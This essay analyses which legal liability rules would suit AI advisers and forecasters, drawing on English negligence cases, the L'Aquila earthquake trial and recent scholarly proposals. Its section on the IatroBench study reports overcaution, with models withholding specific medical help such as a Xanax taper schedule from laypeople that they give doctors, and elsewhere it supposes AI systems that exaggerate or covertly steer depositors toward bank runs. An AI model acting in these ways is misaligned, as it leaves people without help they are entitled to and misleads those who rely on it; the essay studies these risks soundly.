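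## Which liability rule would suit an AI adviser?

Courts have long had rules for human advisers. English law is especially useful here because its judges have decided many cases since the 1990s in which a professional gave a client wrong information and the client then made a decision that turned out badly.

### The mountaineer's knee

A mountaineer worried about his knee asks a doctor to examine it. The doctor examines it carelessly and tells him the knee is fit. The mountaineer goes on an expedition he would otherwise have called off, and suffers an injury that has nothing to do with his knee.

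The doctor's mistake is a but-for cause of the injury, and injuries are a foreseeable result of climbing mountains. But Lord Hoffmann, the judge who invented the example, thought the doctor shouldn't be liable because the injury "would have occurred if the advice had been correct", as quoted in the case summary *Limits of Damages for Negligent Valuations*.

He used the example in SAAMCO, a House of Lords case named after one of the lenders who lost money after surveyors overvalued properties. Under his rule, someone who only has to provide information is responsible for the consequences of that information being wrong. Someone who has to advise on whether to take a course of action must consider all its possible consequences, and is responsible for all the foreseeable loss if they do this carelessly.

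Suppose a surveyor values a building at $1 million when it is worth $800,000, and a lender advances $900,000 on it. The lender wouldn't have made the loan if it had known the true value. Property prices then halve, the borrower stops paying, and the lender sells the building for $400,000. The lender has lost $500,000, but the surveyor owes at most $200,000, the amount of the overvaluation, because the surveyor never took on the job of protecting the lender from a falling market.

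In *BPE Solicitors and another v Hughes-Holland* (2017), the UK Supreme Court applied the rule to a lawyer. Richard Gabriel lent £200,000 to a friend, believing the money would pay to turn a disused heating tower into offices. The friend meant to use most of it to pay off a debt. Gabriel's lawyer had carelessly adapted the loan documents from an earlier deal, so they wrongly described the loan as funding for the development. Gabriel lost almost all the money. He recovered nothing from the lawyer, because the project would have failed even if the friend had spent the whole loan on it.

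Lord Sumption explained that when an adviser supplies only part of the material for a client's decision, the adviser "has no legal responsibility for his decision". He added that this has nothing to do with causation in the usual sense. The result is similar to Hart and Honoré's, since the person who decides bears most of the consequences, but here the client's free choice limits what the adviser has to pay for without breaking the causal link.

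Two decisions from June 2021 made the rule more flexible. In one, the UK Supreme Court's *Khan v Meadows*, a woman asked her doctor's practice whether she carried the gene for hemophilia, and a doctor wrongly led her to believe she didn't. Her son was born with both hemophilia and autism. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the hemophilia, so the mistake was a but-for cause of the costs of both conditions. The court held the doctor liable only for the costs of hemophilia, the risk the woman had asked about. Gatehouse Chambers' *What is the scope of duty in clinical and other professional negligence* points out that it made no difference that autism was foreseeable.

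In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), accountants had wrongly told a lender that it could use a particular accounting method. The lender relied on this advice when it entered into long-term interest rate contracts, and leaving them early cost it more than £32 million. Lower courts rejected its claim for that cost, but the UK Supreme Court allowed it because the accountants had given their advice to establish whether the lender could safely run its business this way. The court halved the damages because the lender had been too ambitious.

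The court said in both cases that judges should ask what risk the information or advice was meant to address. Information and advice are two ends of a spectrum. Lord Hoffmann's question about what would have happened if the information had been correct is only a way to check the answer.

### Is an AI's answer information or advice?

If the English rules are applied to AI by analogy, an AI that publishes the probability of a bank run resembles the surveyor. It supplies one number, which depositors have to weigh against everything else they know. Under *Hughes-Holland*, that number doesn't become advice on the whole decision even if it is decisive for a depositor.

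A conversational assistant can give information or advice. If a depositor asks whether insurance covers her savings, the answer is information. If she asks whether to move the money, and the assistant asks about her plans and recommends leaving it where it is, the assistant is acting more like an investment adviser. One current lawsuit alleges that an assistant provided a schedule for reducing epilepsy medication. If that is true, the schedule was also advice.

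The difference affects how much a company would owe. Suppose the depositor has $150,000 in the bank. The assistant tells her that insurance covers all of it, so she leaves the money there, but insurance covers only $100,000. The bank fails. She loses the uninsured $50,000, and another $5,000 because she can't reach her savings in time to complete a house purchase. If the assistant only had to provide information, the company would owe her $50,000, since the delay would have cost her $5,000 even with full insurance. If the assistant had taken on the whole decision and handled it carelessly, the company could owe $55,000.

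Companies might not avoid the larger damages by labeling every answer as information. The Supreme Court judges the purpose of advice objectively, by looking at why the adviser gave it. A user who has spent an hour describing her finances to an assistant could reasonably believe that it is advising her on what to do. But she would first have to persuade a court that the company owed her a duty of care, which is easier against a professional she has hired than against the provider of a free chatbot.

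Performative forecasts cause a further problem for these rules. If the AI announces a 0.6 chance of a run and the announcement doubles the actual chance to 0.6, the information is correct. An adviser liable only for wrong information would then owe nothing for the added risk.

Lord Hoffmann's question also leads to a strange result for the exaggerator, which announces 1.0 and raises the chance to 0.8. Suppose a depositor arrives too late and loses her savings. If the forecast had been correct, a run would have been certain and she would have lost them anyway, so under this test the company seems not to be liable. The test works for surveyors because a valuation doesn't change what a building is worth, but here the false announcement helped to cause the run. Judges could avoid this result by treating the question as only a check, as the 2021 decisions allow, but they would still need a rule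 about when publishing an accurate forecast is careless.

### Reassurance before an earthquake

A client can usually tell a court how she relied on her surveyor, but reliance is harder to prove when an adviser speaks to a whole city. Italian courts faced this problem after an earthquake hit L'Aquila on April 6, 2009, and killed more than 300 people.

Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a local amateur had been predicting a large earthquake. A government commission of experts met in the city on March 31. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the civil protection official Bernardo De Bernardinis said in a television interview that scientists had told him there was "no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy. The interview was recorded before the meeting but broadcast after it.

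Prosecutors charged him and six scientists with manslaughter. They argued that 29 people who would otherwise have gone outside stayed indoors because of the reassurance and died there. *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* emphasizes that the scientists weren't on trial for failing to predict an earthquake. The case is a good test of causation through listeners because the reassurance could only affect who was inside when the earthquake came.

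*The Earth Will Tremble?* (Benadusi, 2016) describes the main expert evidence about those decisions. The anthropologist Antonello Ciccozzi studied testimony that prosecutors had collected from victims' relatives. Residents had left their homes during each of the strongest tremors before April 6, and Ciccozzi argued that the official reassurance had overridden this local custom.

The custom serves the same purpose as the no-answer forecast for the bank, because it indicates what people would have done if nobody had reassured them. But it is better evidence about the city than about any one family, since after months of tremors some people might have stayed in bed whatever the experts said.

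The trial court convicted all seven in October 2012 and sentenced them to six years in prison. On appeal, the scientists' lawyers argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link between the meeting and what residents did, and that the scientists weren't responsible for De Bernardinis's statements. In November 2014, the appeal court acquitted the six scientists. It reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, clearing him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals a year later, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

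Italian lawyers call this kind of influence "psychic causation". Galluccio (2014), in *Terremoto dell'Aquila e responsabilità penale*, considers how it fits with the idea that people determine their own actions, and describes proof of it as inherently circumstantial. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, contrasts the trial court's use of a social science theory with the appeal court's use of "maxims of experience", generalizations about how people normally behave.

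A criminal court can find that words caused deaths through the decisions of the people who heard them, as the 13 remaining deaths show. The split between the 13 and the 16 suggests that this may be provable for one listener but not another, although the court hadn't yet published its reasons when Scientific American reported the verdict. Other judges, by contrast, later attributed the deaths of seven students to the students' own "incautious conduct" and ordered their families to pay almost €14,000 in legal costs, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*.

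Chat records would make part of this easier for AI, because they preserve exactly what the system told each user. They wouldn't show what the user would have done without the answer, unless she had mentioned her plans earlier. The acquittals also suggest that responsibility might be divided between companies if one builds an accurate forecasting model and another adds the sentence telling depositors not to worry.

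### Rules for a system without intentions

Legal scholars have proposed several rules for AI, mostly with a broader range of systems in mind than advisers.

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that AI programs are risky agents without intentions. If liability depends on intention, people could escape it by having an AI do the harmful thing. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold the people and organizations behind an AI to objective standards. A court might require reasonable care or presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

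A reasonable-care rule could work for an adviser, but the presumption would be unfair to honest forecasters. The matcher foresees that its accurate forecast makes a run more likely, but it doesn't aim to cause one. A court using the presumption would still treat it just like an AI that someone had tuned to cause runs.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, try to distinguish these cases without claiming that an AI has a mind. They would have courts treat a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the care that the law requires. Courts would then use a causal graph to trace responsibility to the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped the system.

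This would suit the case of the operator who bet against the bank, because the system's pursuit of runs could be traced to him. The second feature is less helpful for judging advisers because, as with the foreseeability rule, a better forecaster would look more blameworthy. The first feature can also be hard to observe, since an AI at Perdomo's banks could steer toward runs with accurate forecasts.

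Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, addresses a different defense, in which a developer says nobody could have foreseen the strange way its AI caused an injury. Abungu replies that developers choose to build opaque systems, often because they value performance over predictability, so they shouldn't benefit from the resulting surprises. Abungu argues that US courts deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care should ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable. Injuries from malfunction or misuse, for example, would count even if nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of events. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

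Abungu limits the proposal to personal injuries from highly autonomous agents, so it doesn't cover lost savings or systems that only answer questions. Extending it to advisers would settle very little, because it is always foreseeable that some people will act on bad advice. Nearly every claim would pass this stage, and courts would have to decide those claims at the later stages.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends ordinary negligence as the main rule for companies that develop the most advanced models, partly because negligence takes account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a warning about a bank would save some depositors $50 million and cost others $30 million, and the AI's developer would earn $1 million from publishing it. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $29 million by publishing, so it would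 stay silent. Under negligence, a court could decide that publishing was reasonable because depositors as a whole gained $20 million.

Ramakrishnan would also extend negligence in two ways. Courts would let people recover for economic or emotional harm when a model behaves much like a human who commits a serious wrong. And if a model does something close to an intentional tort or crime, a jury could hear the case without further evidence that the developer was careless. The second change might help the victims of an AI that had learned to exaggerate, since they would rarely know how the developer trained it.

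Ramakrishnan acknowledges the main weakness, which is that liability discourages companies from looking for risks and disclosing them. A company that investigates its model's risks creates evidence that a claimant can use against it. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments urgently need to regulate these models before harm happens, with officials or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly.

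Jane Bambauer, another law professor, wrote a 2023 essay on negligent AI speech that focuses on when a speaker owes anyone a duty. Older cases support a narrow duty for speech. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), readers became ill after relying on a guide to edible mushrooms, and a US appeals court held that the book's information wasn't a product, so the publisher wasn't strictly liable for it. If every writer owed every reader a duty of care, people might publish far less.

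That reasoning fits an AI's public forecast better than its private advice. Unlike a book, an AI giving private advice can ask which mushroom the user is holding. The publisher also hadn't written the guide, whereas an AI company's own system produces the answer. A narrow duty for anything that looks like speech could therefore exempt the conversations in which users rely on an AI most.

### What would developers build?

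Companies would adapt their products to whichever rule courts adopted. The table lists the cheapest ways to reduce liability under several rules. These are inferences from the rules, since the cited proposals include no tests of how developers respond.

| Rule | Cheapest way for a company to reduce its liability |
|---|---|
| Liability for every effect the AI foresees | Refuse to answer, answer vaguely, or predict less about users |
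| No liability if the user chose freely | Add disclaimers and ask users to confirm that the decision is theirs |
| Liability only for wrong information | Give accurate facts and never recommend anything |
| Liability only for intended effects | Reward something that sounds harmless, such as engagement, and don't study its effects |
| Negligence | Take and record the precautions that courts look for, but avoid finding new risks |

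Withheld medical information may be an early example of the first pattern. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests what AI models leave out when they answer medical questions. Of its 60 scenarios, 44 form pairs in which a layperson and a doctor ask about much the same case. In one pair, a patient who has taken a high dose of the sedative Xanax for three years has ten days of pills left, and no doctor will take over the prescription. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Across five answers to each person, Claude Opus always refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose and always gave the doctor one.

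All five models that Gringras could compare left out more for laypeople. The average gap was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 4, where higher scores mean more harmful omissions, and 0.22 with a second AI as the judge. Models were 13.1 percentage points less likely to give laypeople the specific help that safety training tends to discourage, but showed no significant gap for other kinds of help.

Gringras chose scenarios where caution and helpfulness conflict, so the results don't show how often models withhold information in everyday use. The questions in each pair also differed in wording and some clinical details, and a doctor who asks can supervise the patient. In the Xanax example, Claude did warn the patient about stopping suddenly and suggest ways to get a temporary prescription. The benchmark's own model answer described a ten-day schedule as an incomplete emergency measure.

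In *Defensive AI*, Gringras argues that companies train models to say less partly because they fear lawsuits, just as doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves. The paper does not measure whether fear of lawsuits is the cause. Companies might be trying to protect patients, or their training might unintentionally penalize harmful statements more than harmful omissions. Researchers could learn more by comparing models from before and after a change in the law.

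Saying less may not protect companies from liability. Under section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who starts to help another person can be liable if they do it carelessly and increase the risk of harm. Gringras cites a 1935 New York case in which a woman fell ill in a department store. Staff moved her to the store's infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store hadn't owed her medical care, but by moving her it had hidden her from passersby who might have called an ambulance. A chatbot that responds to warning signs of a tumor with vague reassurance could similarly keep a user from seeing a doctor.

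This argument gives companies a reason to avoid half-answers, but they could do that by refusing all medical questions, since US law generally imposes no duty to start helping a stranger. Gringras's rule would therefore work best for companies that have already decided to offer health advice and don't want to lose those customers.

Public forecasters who fear liability will also tend to reassure people if courts punish only false alarms, and to raise the alarm if courts punish only false reassurance. In 1981, two American scientists predicted a devastating earthquake in Lima that never happened. Benadusi reports that property values fell, tourists stayed away and insurance rates rose. Italian officials wanted to avoid that kind of reaction in L'Aquila, and their reassurance led to a manslaughter trial.

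A defense based on users' free choice, by contrast, would reward a company for adding a disclaimer, which costs almost nothing, even if users learn nothing from it. In an experiment mentioned earlier, a warning about AI lowered people's trust in it without reducing the influence of its false information. Courts could require evidence that users had understood the particular risk, which would give companies a reason to test whether their warnings work. Gringras doubts that a disclaimer in the terms of service is a serious defense.

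### Paying for a share of the harm

The way courts calculate damages also affects what companies build. If an AI announces a 0.6 probability of a run for each of 100 banks like the one in the original example, its announcements cause 30 of the 60 runs. The probability that an announcement caused any given run is then 50%, which just fails the usual civil standard of more likely than not, so the company pays nothing.

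If depositors reacted slightly more strongly, at 0.51 instead of 0.5, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.61. About 61 banks would then have runs, and the announcements would have caused about 31 of them. Every claim would pass the test, so a careless company could go from owing nothing to paying for all 61 runs, about twice as many as it caused.

Some US courts avoid this in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), as Gringras describes it, a late cancer diagnosis reduced a man's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with a timely diagnosis, but Washington State's highest court allowed a claim for the 14-point reduction.

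If courts did something similar for the 60 banks and awarded half of each loss, the company would pay for the equivalent of 30 runs, which is the harm its announcements caused. That would give it a good reason to look for safer ways to publish. But the lost-chance rule developed around medical care, and extending it to lost savings would be a large step. Courts would also need a reliable estimate of how many runs would have happened without the announcements, which might require withholding forecasts from some banks.

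### Matching the duty to the task

No single rule in these proposals handles both a public forecast and a private conversation well. The English cases suggest a combination, although none of the sources proposes it for AI. The basic rule would be negligence, and its scope would depend on what the AI had taken on.

The maker of a system that publishes forecasts would have to take reasonable care to make them accurate. If the maker had reason to expect a strong reaction, it would also have to take care over how and when to publish. It wouldn't be responsible for everything readers decided to do. The maker of an assistant that guides a user through a whole decision would have to take reasonable care over the foreseeable consequences for that user. Someone who deliberately built a system to steer people toward harm couldn't use those people's free choices as a defense.

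One objection is that companies would redesign their assistants to stay on the information side. An assistant might list six treatment options and refuse to say which is best, even when one clearly is. The objective test from *Manchester Building Society* partly answers this, since a court can look past the format to what the user reasonably relied on the assistant to do. Another objection is that the second duty for forecasters is vague, because courts have little experience with accurate forecasts that cause harm. Regulators could help by setting standards for publishing forecasts about banks, elections and other subjects that forecasts can strongly affect.

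### Training records as evidence

If deliberate steering has its own rule, companies will need a way to show that they didn't do it. They could offer as evidence a record of consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects an AI for the effects of its answers.

A company accused of tuning its AI to cause runs could cite in its defense the reward code, the training data and its reasons for choosing one version of the model over another. No source here discusses this use of training records, but the argument for it is fairly strong. Mukherjee and Chang would treat a system's pursuit of goals as evidence of intent, and training on an objective that leaves out runs does not directly reward causing them.

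The record would be stronger evidence if the company had made it before the dispute and an outside auditor had checked it. Even then, it would describe how the company trained the model, not what the model had learned, and a network can acquire goals its developers didn't choose. The record also wouldn't cover the code that selects which answer to publish, or a customer who showed depositors only the most frightening forecasts from an honest forecaster.

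A negligence claim doesn't depend on purpose, so the record wouldn't defeat one. Nobody needed to show that De Bernardinis wanted people to die in L'Aquila, or that the doctor in *Khan* wanted to mislead her patient. In a claim over a bank run, the court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable care, given how depositors were likely to react.

The record might even help the depositors, because it would show that the company knew its forecasts could influence people and had deliberately kept those effects out of training, so that the AI wasn't rewarded even for avoiding harm. The company would have to show what else it had done to protect the depositors, such as checking the likely reaction before publishing each forecast.
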